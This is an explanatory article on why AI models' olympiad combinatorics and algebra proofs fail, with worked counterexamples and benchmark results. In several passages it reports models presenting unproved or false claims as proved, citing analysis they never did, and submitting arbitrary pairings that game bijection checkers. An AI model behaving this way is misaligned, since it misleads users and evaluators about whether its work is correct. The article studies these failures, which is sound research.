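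Finding the error in a proof helps less when the proof is missing the key idea. Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of a problem about a social network with 2019 users. If a user has two friends who are not friends with each other, a move makes those two become friends and ends their friendships with the first user. The task is to prove that, from a particular starting network, some sequence of moves leaves everyone with at most one friend.

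The model proposed making moves until nobody had more than one friend, and wrongly claimed that a move would always be available until then. If three users are friends with each other and with nobody else, each has two friends and no move can change that. A verifier could point out this counterexample, but the model would still need to find a way of choosing moves that avoids this situation, which is most of the problem's difficulty.

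The evaluators called this a proposal without verification, but "false lemma" would also fit, because the solution depends on a false claim about when a move is available. So even when a label names a faulty step, the rest of the proof may not be worth keeping.

If a proof is missing the idea it needs, the model has to find a different approach, and another attempt does not always provide one. Petrov and colleagues found that models often used the same wrong strategy in all four attempts at a 2025 USAMO problem.

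## Why do unchecked bijections, counting arguments and constructions fail?

A combinatorial proof often states several claims in a short phrase, such as "pair each path with its reflection" or "by symmetry". Readers who know the technique tend to fill in the missing checks from memory. But the phrase reads the same whether or not those checks would succeed, so a skipped check can be hard to notice.

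| Step in the proof | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Bijection | The rule gives exactly one output for each input, the output belongs to the target set, no two inputs share an output, and every element of the target set is an output |
| Counting by a series of choices | Every object arises from the same number of choice sequences |
| Symmetry | The rearrangement preserves every condition in the problem, as well as the quantity in question |
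| Construction | The object exists for every size that the problem allows and meets all the conditions |

Most of these checks take only a line or two, and a small example often exposes a mistake. But some mistakes only appear at the fourth or sixth case.

### Checking a bijection

A rule is "well defined" if it gives exactly one output for each input. GPT-5.5 checked this properly in a solution to a 2009 USAMO problem that Zhang and colleagues print in full. The problem concerns polygons made of unit squares, coloured like a chessboard, that dominoes can tile. The model matched each tiling with a height function, which assigns an integer to each corner of each square. One corner on the boundary has height 0. Moving along the side of a square with white on the left adds 1 to the height, or subtracts 3 if a domino lies across that side. Moving the other way reverses the change.

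The rule makes sense only if all routes to the same corner give the same height. A domino crosses exactly one side of each square, so a trip around one square changes the height by 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. If the polygon has no holes, this makes any two routes agree. But on a 3 × 3 board with the centre square missing, no domino crosses the sides of the hole, so a trip around it changes the height by 4, and the corner where the trip began gets two different heights.

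GPT-5.5 stated and used the fact that the polygon has no holes. It also checked the other direction by showing that the four changes around a square are each 1 or −3 and add up to 0, so exactly one is −3, which shows where the domino goes.

Whether a rule is injective, meaning that no two inputs share an output, can depend on a condition the rule doesn't seem to use. Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, looked for bijections with OpenEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and the highest-scoring versions are kept. One problem was to find a bijection from a set of paths to the Dyck paths of the same length, which never go below the diagonal. The paths in the first set run from (0,0) to (2*n*,2*n*) in unit steps north (N) and east (E), and avoid every point on the diagonal with odd coordinates, such as (1,1) and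 (3,3).

The system found a correct bijection after 60 rounds. This bijection cuts the path at its first return to the diagonal and removes the first and last steps of the part before the cut, leaving *X*. If that part lay below the diagonal, the bijection also swaps N and E throughout *X*, so *X* is always a Dyck path. Applying the same procedure to the part after the cut gives another Dyck path, *Y*. The output is N*X*E*Y* if the first part lay above the diagonal and N*Y*E*X* if it lay below.

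To reverse the map, we have to tell these two cases apart. The original path meets the diagonal only at points with even coordinates, so *X* has an odd number of north steps and *Y* has an even number. Every non-empty Dyck path can be written in exactly one way as N*A*E*B*, where *A* and *B* are Dyck paths. If *A* has an odd number of north steps, the original path started above the diagonal. Otherwise, it started below.

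If a proof dropped the ban on odd points and used the same map for all paths from (0,0) to (*m*,*m*), the description of the map could stay the same, and the outputs would still be exactly the Dyck paths. But the map would not be injective, because NE and EN would both go to NE.

Another problem asked for a bijection from the Dyck paths from (0,0) to (*n*,*n*) to the permutations of 1 to *n* in which no three entries decrease from left to right. The two sets are the same size. None of the OpenEvolve runs found a bijection, although GPT-5 had produced a known one when asked directly. The best program reached only those permutations that also have no four entries in the relative order 3142. For *n* = 4, it reached every permutation in the set except 3142 itself, so 14 paths mapped to 13 permutations and two paths must have had the same output.

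A permutation of three or fewer numbers can't contain a pattern of length four. If the program follows the same rule at those sizes, it gives a bijection for *n* = 1, 2 and 3. A proof that described the map and tested it on those cases would look well supported.

A map can also be a bijection and still be the wrong one. Brown and colleagues asked models for a map on Dyck paths that exchanges two quantities, area and bounce. The models often replaced their whole program with the zeta map, a well-known bijection, and stated that it solved the problem. The new path's bounce does equal the old path's area, but the new path's area equals a third quantity of the old path, dinv, instead of the old path's bounce.

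Some of the programs were circular. They listed the elements of both sets and paired them in order, first with first, second with second. This gives a bijection only if the sets have the same size, which is usually what a bijection in an olympiad proof is meant to prove.

Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues tested newer models on 30 problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026), all but one open when they compiled the set. Nine require a bijection, and most of the rest require a rule that assigns a number to each object. For a bijection, a program checks that every output belongs to the target set and that the map and its proposed inverse undo each other. It also repeats the test with the objects in a different order to catch submissions that assign outputs by order of arrival and so don't give a well-defined map.

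With two hours per problem, GPT-6 Astra produced nothing that passed both the program and a model judge. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21 of the problems, and Cainelli and colleagues consider 10 of the solutions genuine. At least four others relied on some form of cheating, such as an arbitrary pairing.

These are research problems, so failure on them is weak evidence of how often olympiad proofs contain a false bijection. A documented example from a model's olympiad solution is hard to find. None of the six solutions that Zhang and colleagues print in full contains a false bijection, and their error categories wouldn't show how common such errors are, because a proof that lacks the bijection it needs counts as missing its core mechanism, while one that contains a false bijection could count as a false lemma.

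### Counting the same hand twice

How many five-card hands from an ordinary deck contain at least one ace? A tempting argument is to choose one of the four aces and then choose any four of the other 51 cards, which gives

$$4\binom{51}{4}=999{,}600.$$

Every hand with an ace does arise this way, and every choice does produce such a hand. But the correct number is 886,656, which is the number of all hands minus the number with no ace:

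$$\binom{52}{5}-\binom{48}{5}=2{,}598{,}960-1{,}712{,}304.$$

The first method counts a hand with *k* aces *k* times, because any of its aces could have been the one chosen first. There are 778,320 hands with one ace, 103,776 with two, 4,512 with three and 48 with four, and

$$778{,}320+2\cdot 103{,}776+3\cdot 4{,}512+4\cdot 48=999{,}600.$$

With a deck of two aces and two other cards, the method gives 2 · 3 = 6 two-card hands containing at least one ace. Only six hands are possible, and one of them has no ace, so the correct answer is 5. The method counts the pair of aces twice.

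One repair is to make the first choice unique, for example by requiring it to be the hand's first ace in a fixed order of suits. If that is the ace of spades, the other four cards can be any of the remaining 51. If it is the next ace in the order, the ace of spades is no longer available, which leaves 50 cards, and so on. The total is then

$$\binom{51}{4}+\binom{50}{4}+\binom{49}{4}+\binom{48}{4}=886{,}656.$$

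Dividing by the number of repetitions is another common repair, but it works only if that number is the same for every object. Suppose each of four beads on a ring is black or white, and two rings count as the same if one is a rotation of the other. There are 16 colourings and four rotations, so dividing gives 16 ÷ 4 = 4 rings, but there are six. There is one ring each with no, one, three and four black beads, and there are two with two black beads, which can be next to each other or opposite. The all-black ring comes from a single colouring, so dividing by four counts it as a quarter of a ring.

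### Symmetries that break a condition

Solvers often rearrange a problem into a more convenient form and say that this loses no generality. Reordering the columns of a table, for instance, preserves the row and column totals but can separate adjacent cells, so it is valid only if adjacency doesn't matter in the problem.

Matilda's tiling problem from the 2025 IMO shows how wrong an answer this can produce. Reordering the columns can always move the uncovered squares onto the diagonal while keeping exactly one in each row and column. If reordering also kept the number of tiles the same, the diagonal would be as good as any other arrangement, and the minimum would be 4048 tiles instead of 2112.

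The five-tile arrangement on the 4 × 4 grid refutes this. Its uncovered squares are in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3 of the four rows. Putting the columns in that order moves the uncovered squares onto the diagonal, and covering the rest of the grid then takes six tiles. The reordering cuts the central 2 × 2 tile in half because it moves that tile's two columns to opposite edges of the grid.

Model verifiers can also miss this kind of error. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a proof that they accepted even though it relied on an invalid column permutation. A counterexample refuted the proof's claimed optimum.

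### A pattern that lasts for five cases

In the labyrinth problem that Mahdavi and colleagues describe, a model guessed a formula from three cases, and the formula was correct. But a formula that fits even five cases can be wrong. For example, when chords join every pair of *n* points on a circle, and no three chords meet at one point inside it, they divide the disc into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for *n* = 1 to 5. The formula 2^(*n*−1) fits all five cases, but for *n* = 6 it gives 32 regions when there are only 31.

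To find the formula, add the chords one at a time. Each new chord creates one extra region, plus another for every earlier chord that it crosses. The total is therefore 1, plus the number of chords, plus the number of crossings. Any four of the points determine exactly one crossing, and every crossing comes from exactly one set of four points. This is a bijection, so the number of regions is

$$1+\binom{n}{2}+\binom{n}{4}=\binom{n-1}{0}+\binom{n-1}{1}+\binom{n-1}{2}+\binom{n-1}{3}+\binom{n-1}{4}.$$

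The right-hand side counts the subsets of an (*n* − 1)-element set that have at most four elements. When *n* is 5 or less, that includes every subset, which is why the number of regions is exactly 2^(*n*−1). When *n* is 6, it leaves out the one subset with all five elements, so the number of regions is 31 instead of 32 and the doubling stops.

The condition on the placement of the points also matters. In a regular hexagon, the three longest chords all pass through the centre. Three different sets of four points determine that same crossing, so the map is no longer injective, and there are only 30 regions.

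### GPT-5.5's zig-zag

IMO 2022 Problem 6 is about an *n* × *n* board that contains each number from 1 to *n*² once. A valley is a cell whose number is smaller than those of all its neighbours, the cells that share a side with it. An uphill path starts at a valley and moves from neighbour to neighbour, always to a larger number, and a single valley counts as a path. The task is to find the smallest possible number of uphill paths. The answer is

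$$2n(n-1)+1.$$

GPT-5.5 proved the lower bound correctly. There are 2*n*(*n* − 1) pairs of neighbouring cells. For each pair, the model started at the smaller number and kept moving to a smaller neighbour until it reached a valley. Reversing that walk and adding the larger cell of the pair gives an uphill path that ends with those two cells. Different pairs give different paths, and the cell containing 1 is one more path by itself.

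The model then had to show that some board reaches this bound. It planned to delete a set *S* of cells, no two of them neighbours, so that the remaining cells form a tree, meaning they are connected without loops. It would number the remaining cells 1, 2, 3 and so on outwards along the tree from any starting cell, then put the largest numbers in the deleted cells. Every remaining cell except the first has exactly one smaller neighbour, so one uphill path ends there. Each deleted cell then adds one path per neighbour, and the total is 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1.

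This plan works if *S* exists, and the bound can't be reached without such a set. On a board that reaches the bound, let *S* be the cells with no larger neighbour. No two cells in *S* can be neighbours. Exactly one uphill path must end at each cell outside *S*, since otherwise some pair of neighbours would give more than one path. Each cell outside *S* except the single valley therefore has exactly one smaller neighbour, and the cells outside *S* form a tree. So the entire second half of the problem is to find *S* for every *n*.

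GPT-5.5 dealt with it in one sentence. It wrote that a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" works, "deleting one cell from each elementary square" (a 2 × 2 block). It also wrote that no two deleted cells are adjacent and that the remaining cells are connected and have no loops, but it needed to prove these properties.

A short calculation tests the claim. Write deg(*v*) for the number of neighbours of cell *v*. Deleting *S* removes the sum of deg(*v*) over *S* from the 2*n*(*n* − 1) neighbouring pairs, and no pair goes twice because no two deleted cells are neighbours. A tree has one fewer edge than it has vertices, so

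$$2n(n-1)-\sum_{v\in S}\deg(v)=n^2-|S|-1,$$

and therefore

$$\sum_{v\in S}\bigl(\deg(v)-1\bigr)=(n-1)^2.$$

When *n* is at least 2, a deleted corner contributes 1 to this sum, any other deleted border cell contributes 2, and a deleted interior cell contributes 3.

Suppose the pattern deletes exactly one cell from each 2 × 2 block. There are (*n* − 1)² blocks, so adding up the number of blocks that contain each deleted cell must also give (*n* − 1)². A corner lies in one block, any other border cell in two and an interior cell in four. Both sums therefore count a corner once and any other border cell twice, but the earlier sum counts an interior cell three times and this one counts it four times. They can agree only if *S* contains no interior cells. When *n* is 4 or more, some 2 × 2 blocks lie entirely in the interior and would have no deleted cell, so the pattern is impossible.

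It does work for *n* = 2, where one can delete any cell, and for *n* = 3, where deleting the four corners leaves a plus sign. So checking the smallest boards wouldn't expose this mistake either.

The phrase could instead mean at least one cell from each block. Every suitable set satisfies this, because four remaining cells in a 2 × 2 block would form a loop. But then the phrase doesn't specify which cells to delete.

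Suitable sets do exist for every *n*. The following pattern gives one, repeating every six rows:

| Row of the pattern | Cells to delete |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Even columns |
| 3 | Odd columns, except column 1 |
| 4 | Column 1 only |
| 5 | Odd columns, except column 1 |
| 6 | Even columns |

The top row of the board is row 3 of the pattern if *n* is a multiple of 3, and row 1 otherwise.

Rows 1, 4, 7 and so on form long horizontal branches. Away from the left edge, each remaining cell between two branches touches only one of them and has no other remaining neighbour, so it can't create a loop. At the left edge, exactly one connection joins each branch to the next. Multiples of 3 need a special case because the usual pattern would end just before a new branch, leaving some cells in the last row isolated once *n* is 6 or more.

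For *n* = 4, the pattern deletes four cells, which hold the numbers 13 to 16 on this board:

$$\begin{matrix}1&2&3&4\\6&13&5&14\\7&8&15&12\\16&9&10&11\end{matrix}$$

One uphill path ends at each of the 12 remaining cells. The deleted cells have 4, 3, 4 and 2 neighbours, so another 13 paths end at those cells. The total is 25, which is 2 · 4 · 3 + 1.

The deleted cells in rows 2 and 3 do form a zig-zag, so GPT-5.5 may have had something similar in mind. It left out the treatment of the edges and the proof that the rest is a tree. The proof alone earned a 6 because the marking guidelines allow 6 points for a solution that proves the bound and has a gap only in the construction. None of the 40 attempts by ten models at this problem earned both full marks for the proof and a pass for the witness.

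Gemini 3.1 Pro's solution to IMO 2020 Problem 4 fully specifies a construction. There are *n*² stations at different heights on a mountain, and two companies run cable cars between them. Within each company, no two cars may share a starting point or a finishing point, and a car that starts higher must also finish higher. The construction has to give each company *n*² − *n* cars without letting both companies link the same two stations.

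The model numbered the stations from bottom to top. Company A runs a car from station *i* to station *i* + 1 unless *i* is a multiple of *n*, and company B runs one from *i* to *i* + *n* whenever that station exists. When the numbers are written in rows of *n*, company A links stations in the same row and company B links stations in the same column. A row and a column share only one station, so the companies never link the same two stations. The model also checked that cars that start higher finish higher. This argument covers every *n*, whereas ComBench's program checks the witness only for *n* = 33.

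### A tree with loops and an impossible invariant

On another problem, USAMO 2020 Problem 4, the claim that something is a tree was false. The task is to find the largest possible number of matches among 100 different pairs of non-negative integers, where two pairs (*a*,*b*) and (*c*,*d*) match if *ad* − *bc* is 1 or −1.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proof treated the pairs as vertices of a graph, with an edge for each match. It relied on the supposedly well-known fact that this graph is a tree, which would limit 100 vertices to at most 99 edges. But (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) all match each other, so the graph contains a cycle and is not a tree.

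The model's example was the list (1,0), (1,1), and so on up to (1,99), in which each pair matches the next. This list does have 99 matches, which made the false bound of 99 look exact. But replacing the last pair with (0,1) leaves 98 of those matches and adds 99 more, because (0,1) matches every other pair in the list. The new total of 197 is the true maximum.

Kimi K2.6 made a different mistake on USAMO 2021 Problem 3. A player places three stones at a time in an L-shape on empty cells of an *n* × *n* board, and can clear any full row or column. The board can become empty again exactly when *n* is a multiple of 3. Kimi K2.6 found a sequence of moves that works for those values, and ComBench's program accepted it.

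To rule out other values, the model put the columns into three groups, with every third column in the same group, and counted the stones in each group as *N*₀, *N*₁ and *N*₂. Its proof included the false claim that placing an L-shape always adds 1 to each of the differences *N*₀ − *N*₁, *N*₁ − *N*₂ and *N*₂ − *N*₀. The differences always add up to 0, so they can't all increase. For example, placing two stones in the first group and one in the second changes them by 1, 1 and −2. The proof got 1 point out of 7.

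### Which problems models find hardest

If miscounting were the main weakness of these models, one would expect them to do worst on counting problems. They actually do much better on those than on most of ComBench:

| Category | Problems | Average of ten models | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and construction | 24 | 22.9% | 48.1% (GPT-5.5) |
| Operations and strategies | 23 | 31.6% | 65.5% (GPT-5.5) |
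| Extremal problems | 35 | 34.1% | 69.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| Counting | 7 | 59.4% | 94.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| Graph theory | 11 | 59.6% | 75.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Existence and construction problems require the solver to determine whether an object exists or to produce one. They make up 24% of the benchmark but account for about 36% of the points GPT-5.5 lost. Counting problems account for about 1%.

Failed witness checks can't explain much of this. Only 7 of the 24 existence and construction problems require a separate witness, and the other 17 are marked on the proof alone. The models did better on the 35 extremal problems, even though 28 of those require a witness.

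The counting average is less reliable than the others because it covers only seven problems, each worth 14% of it. The categories may also differ in how hard their problems are for people, which ComBench doesn't control for. Counting steps also appear throughout the other categories, as in the lower bound for uphill paths, so a miscount can invalidate a proof listed under another category.

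## How do invalid algebra proofs differ?

An algebra proof is mostly equations and inequalities, and a reader can often expose a false one by substituting numbers. Some unsound steps are harder to catch because every formula is correct and the mistake is in the words between them, such as "for all *x*" where the proof has only dealt with one *x* at a time.

### One sign for each *x*, or one sign for all

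A functional equation problem asks for every function that satisfies a given condition. Take the functions *f* from the real numbers to the real numbers with

$$f(xf(x)+f(y))=f(x)^2+y$$

for all *x* and *y*. Setting *x* = 0 gives *f*(*f*(*y*)) = *f*(0)² + *y*. The right-hand side takes every real value, so *f* does too, and some number *a* has *f*(*a*) = 0. Setting *x* = *a* then gives *f*(*f*(*y*)) = *y*. Now replace *x* with *f*(*x*) in the original equation. The left-hand side stays the same, but the right-hand side becomes *x*² + *y*, so *f*(*x*)² = *x*².

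From *f*(*x*)² = *x*², a careless solver concludes that either *f*(*x*) = *x* for all *x* or *f*(*x*) = −*x* for all *x*, and checks that both functions work. The answer is correct, but the proof has a gap. The equation only shows that *f*(*x*) is *x* or −*x* at each *x* separately, so the sign could still vary with *x*, as it does for *f*(*x*) = |*x*|.

The gap takes two lines to close. Suppose *f*(*p*) = *p* and *f*(*q*) = −*q* for nonzero *p* and *q*. Setting *x* = *p* and *y* = *q* gives *f*(*p*² − *q*) = *p*² + *q*. But *f*(*p*² − *q*) must be *p*² − *q* or *q* − *p*², which would make *q* or *p* zero, respectively.

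With other equations, the same shortcut gives a wrong answer. Suppose *f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*) and *f*(*x*)² = *x*². A solver who tests only *x* and −*x* finds that *x* works and −*x* doesn't, but misses |*x*|, which also works.

Problem 5 of the 2026 IMO has a less obvious version of this trap. As stated by Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, it asks for all functions from the positive reals to the positive reals with

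$$\sqrt{\frac{x^2+f(y)^2}{2}}\;\ge\;\frac{f(x)+y}{2}\;\ge\;\sqrt{xf(y)}.$$

Setting *x* = *f*(*y*) makes both outer expressions equal to *f*(*y*), so the middle one must equal it too. This gives *f*(*f*(*y*)) − *f*(*y*) = *f*(*y*) − *y*, which means that each further application of *f* adds the same amount, *c*. If *c* were negative, the values would eventually become negative, so *c* ≥ 0. Every function *f*(*x*) = *x* + *c* with *c* ≥ 0 satisfies the condition. A proof that stops here is incomplete, because *c* came from one starting value *y*, and another starting value might have a different *c*.

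Ruling this out takes two more arguments. Suppose two starting values have different positive steps, *c* and *d*. Applying *f* repeatedly to each gives two sequences that grow without limit, so we can choose a large *x* from the first and a *y* from the second such that *x* and *f*(*y*) differ by at most *d*. The middle expression is the average of *x* and *f*(*y*) plus (*c* − *d*)/2. The outer expressions both get arbitrarily close to that average as the numbers grow, so *c* = *d*.

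In the remaining case, some points have step 0 and others have step *c* > 0. If *x* has step *c* and *y* has step 0, the left-hand inequality implies that they are at least *c* apart. But if we move from one kind of point to the other in increments shorter than *c*, some increment must join two points of different kinds, and those points are less than *c* apart.

### Inequalities and the obvious point

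Inequality proofs often go wrong when a solver checks the most natural case and assumes that it is the extreme one. An example in Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, takes positive *x*, *y* and *z* that add up to 1, and asks for the smallest *C* such that

$$xy(y+4z)+yz(z+4x)+zx(x+4y)\le C.$$

At *x* = *y* = *z* = 1/3, the left-hand side is 5/9, which is the right answer. However, evaluating one point proves only that *C* can't be smaller than 5/9, not that 5/9 is large enough.

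The guess fails if the problem changes slightly. The left-hand side expands to *xy*² + *yz*² + *zx*² + 12*xyz*. Without the last term, the value at the centre is 1/9, or about 0.111, but *x* = 0.33, *y* = 0.66, *z* = 0.01 gives about 0.145. The smallest valid *C* is now 4/27, which the expression approaches as *z* goes to 0 and *x* to 1/3. A solver who uses calculus can still make the mistake by stopping at the centre, which is still a critical point because the derivative there is zero in every direction that keeps the sum at 1. The largest values are near the boundary.

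A valid proof for both versions starts from the fact that rotating the variables (*x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, *z* to *x*) doesn't change the expression. We can therefore assume that *x* lies between the other two. Then

$$x(y+z)^2-(xy^2+yz^2+zx^2+xyz)=z(x-y)(z-x)\ge 0,$$

and *x*(*y* + *z*)² = *x*(1 − *x*)² is at most 4/27. This settles the version without the last term. In the original, the remaining 11*xyz* is at most 11/27, which brings the total to 15/27 = 5/9.

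Assuming *x* ≥ *y* ≥ *z* would be invalid, because swapping two variables changes the expression. In the version without the last term, the assumption leads to 1/8 instead of 4/27. Making this assumption is the algebraic counterpart of reordering the columns in Matilda's grid.

A simpler mistake is to multiply an inequality by a quantity of unknown sign, because a negative multiplier reverses the inequality. For example, multiplying both sides of *x*/(*x* − 1) ≥ 2 by *x* − 1 without considering its sign gives *x* ≥ 2*x* − 2, and so *x* ≤ 2. This wrongly includes *x* = 0, which makes the left-hand side 0. The correct solution is 1 < *x* ≤ 2.

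### Correct answers with unsound proofs

Sheng and colleagues built a benchmark, IneqMath, to measure how often models reach the right answer to an inequality problem through invalid reasoning. IMO-level medallists wrote 200 new test problems for it, so models could not have seen them in training. In 96 problems the model must find the best constant in an inequality, and in the other 104 it must choose which relation (such as ≤ or >) holds between two expressions. Each problem has a short answer that a program or another model can check, but the model being tested is also instructed to give rigorous steps.

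Five model judges mark each solution. One compares the final answer with the correct one, and each of the others looks for a single kind of flaw:

- a general conclusion that rests on particular numbers
- a missing or unjustified step
- a decimal approximation used where the argument needs an exact value
- a wrong calculation, which the judge finds by turning the arithmetic into Python code

A solution counts as sound only if it passes all five checks. On human-labelled solutions, the judges for the first three flaws were right 91% to 96% of the time, but the calculation judge was right only 71% of the time. A single judge asked to look for everything at once agreed poorly with the human labels.

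The 29 models in the original study gave the right answer 43.0% of the time on average, but only 5.0% of their solutions passed every check. The judges found logical gaps in 85.0% of solutions, generalisation from examples in 59.7%, and invalid approximations in 26.9%, but wrong calculations in only 6.8%.

IneqMath's public leaderboard includes several models that came out after the first tests:

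| Model | Token limit | Correct answer | Correct and sound | No logical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 10,000 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 17.5% |
| Grok 3 mini | 10,000 | 71.5% | 6.0% | 19.5% |
| Grok 4 | 40,000 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 40,000 | 73.0% | 9.5% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 40,000 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30,000 | 68.0% | 43.5% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 30,000 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 69.0% |

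Grok 4 had the most correct answers on the leaderboard, but GPT-5 had almost six times as many sound solutions as it did. The models also made different errors. DeepSeek-R1 misused approximations in four-fifths of its solutions, while GPT-5 rarely did this and lost most of its marks for reasoning to logical gaps.

The original averages probably make the models of early 2025 look worse than they were, because the default limit was 10,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7.0% of the answers right with that limit and 68.0% with 30,000 tokens. Short answers also make the gap wider than it might be on ordinary proof problems, because a model can often guess a constant from the case *x* = *y* = *z*.

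The leaderboard has no models newer than August 2025, so it doesn't show whether the gap persists in the models that got perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. Those models did solve Problem 5, which involves a chain of inequalities, but one problem is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

### Is algebra easier for models than combinatorics?

In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that models wrote correct proofs more often in algebra and number theory than in combinatorics, geometry, probability and number sequences. The ten models' overall scores ranged from 14.0% to 59.5%. The comparison between subjects is fairly rough, since the 200 problems covered nine subjects, an average of 22 each, and each model had one attempt. The team also told models not to use coordinates in geometry, a method they tend to rely on. Olympiads usually count sequences as algebra, so the models were weaker in part of what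 a contestant would call algebra.

Luong and colleagues published a larger comparison, although it covers final answers and not proofs. They gave 13 models 100 problems in each of four subjects. The table shows four of the stronger models, along with the number of problems at the level of the hardest IMO questions:

| | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems, out of 100 | 11 | 47 | 46 |
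| GPT-5 | 69.9% | 71.2% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 77.1% | 48.0% |
| Grok 4 | 75.5% | 80.9% | 55.9% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version) | 85.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% |

The gap between algebra and combinatorics scores is hard to interpret because the algebra problems were much easier. Number theory is a better comparison for combinatorics because the two had almost the same mix of difficulty levels. All 13 models scored higher in number theory than in combinatorics, ten of them by more than 20 points. This is good evidence that combinatorics is unusually hard for these models. The evidence that algebra is easy for them is weak, since ten models scored lower in algebra than in number theory even though the algebra problems were easier.

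Evidence from 2026 is thinner. The perfect IMO scores can't show a difference between subjects, and ComBench has no algebra problems to compare with its combinatorics. The official graders gave the Nemotron system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* 30 out of 42, with full marks on Problem 5, the algebra problem, but only one point on Problem 6, which is number theory. The team's development set had six algebra and eight combinatorics problems, but the main results are totals for all 30 problems. GPT-5.5 scored much lower on ComBench than on the USAMO, which suggests that combinatorics was still a weakness in mid-2026, but this comparison doesn't measure how the model does on algebra of equal difficulty.

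### Why there might be a difference

One plausible explanation, which none of these studies tested, is that algebra is easier to check along the way. If a model expands a product incorrectly, it can find the error by substituting numbers and comparing the two sides. It can also check the expansion with a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas exactly. For some inequalities, software can handle the whole problem. *IneqAgent* (2026) combines a language model with symbolic computation and counts an inequality as solved only if Lean accepts the proof.

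In combinatorics, the mistake often comes before the first formula. For example, when a proof overcounts the five-card hands with at least one ace, the multiplication is correct, and finding the error requires checking the count against the hands themselves.

The models' behavior partly fits this explanation. Epoch AI reports that AI systems struggled with the geometric part of Problem 1 at the 2025 IMO, then got past it "with lots of algebra". Models may turn problems into algebra when they can because they are more reliable at algebra. But they may also have seen more algebra in training, which would explain the difference without involving checking.

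The IneqMath results also count against a simple version of the explanation. Missing arguments were the most common flaw, and wrong calculations, which software catches most easily, were the rarest. Writing a proof that a computer can check is also not always easy. When the team translated the problems into Lean, the best of the specialised provers solved only 14.0% of them in 32 attempts each, according to IneqMath's project page. Line-by-line checking also misses the error in the functional equation. A computer algebra system would accept every line up to *f*(*x*)² = *x*², because those lines are all correct, but the unsound step is the sentence that follows.

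## Why do models present unproved claims as proved?

People who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know they failed. When Petrov and colleagues tested models on the 2025 USAMO, the models presented almost every solution as complete, including the many that earned no points. In two exceptions, o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous solution to Problem 2.

Researchers have suggested several causes, including training that rewards only the final answer, a tendency to accept the question's claims as true, and a failure to learn to admit failure. The evidence about rewards is the strongest because some experiments changed the reward while keeping the model the same.

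### When only the answer counts

Reasoning models learn much of their mathematics through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the solutions that reached the correct answer more likely. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Training that rewards only correct final answers can reinforce an unjustified assumption whenever it leads to the right number. In the UKMT problem about ten L-shapes, a solution that proves that the pieces nest and one that merely assumes it both reach 2025, so both get a reward of 1. A careful proof that ends with an arithmetic error in 45 × 45 gets 0.

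In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models trained on final answers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mathematics graduate students checked the models' solutions to 146 competition problems. The answer was right in 80.1% of cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 39.7%. On the 31 IMO problems in the set, the models gave 13 correct answers and no sound solutions.

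One problem gives *f*(0) = 1008 and two conditions that hold for every real *x*:

$$f(x+4)-f(x)\le 2(x+1),\qquad f(x+12)-f(x)\ge 6(x+5).$$

The task is to find *f*(2016)/2016. The model assumed that *f* was quadratic, found the only quadratic that fits, and got 504, which is correct. But *f* doesn't have to be quadratic, since adding sin(π*x*/2) to the model's function gives another one that fits. A valid proof applies the first inequality three times:

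$$f(x+12)-f(x)\le 2(x+1)+2(x+5)+2(x+9)=6(x+5).$$

Together with the second condition, this forces equality throughout. Each step of 4 therefore adds exactly 2(*x* + 1), and adding up the 504 steps from 0 to 2016 gives the answer.

Another solution contains an outright bluff. The task is to find the largest possible root of *x*⁵ − 10*x*³ + *ax*² + *bx* + *c*, given that all five roots are real. The model assumed that the other four roots were equal and got 4, again the right answer. The only bound it derived was √20, or about 4.47. It then claimed that "discriminant analysis" ruled out anything larger than 4, but the solution includes no such analysis. A short argument would have been enough. The roots add up to 0 and their squares to 20, so if *m* is the largest root, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives *m*² ≤ 4(20 − *m*²), and therefore *m* ≤ 4.

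These results show that models trained on final answers often reason badly. They don't establish that this training causes the bad reasoning, because the study didn't compare these models with similar ones trained with a different reward.

The 2025 USAMO solutions contain more direct evidence of the training. Developers usually tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models boxed an answer on proof problems that didn't call for one. Problem 5 asks for every positive integer *k* that makes a certain expression an integer for all *n*. QwQ correctly worked out that all even *k* work, then boxed only the number 2. The box almost certainly comes from training on short answers, but this formatting habit doesn't explain why a model would skip a step in an argument.

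### Same model, different reward

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of two ways to train models on school word problems. Models that received feedback only on their final answers got about as many answers right as models that received feedback on their steps. Getting the steps right as well required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct answers, the lowest rate of faulty reasoning was 3.4%, compared with 14.0% in earlier work.

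In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on competition problems. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding either correct final answers or whole solutions, which a second model scored against a rubric for each problem. The rubric reward cut "miracle steps", sudden jumps to a correct result with no valid derivation, by 71%.

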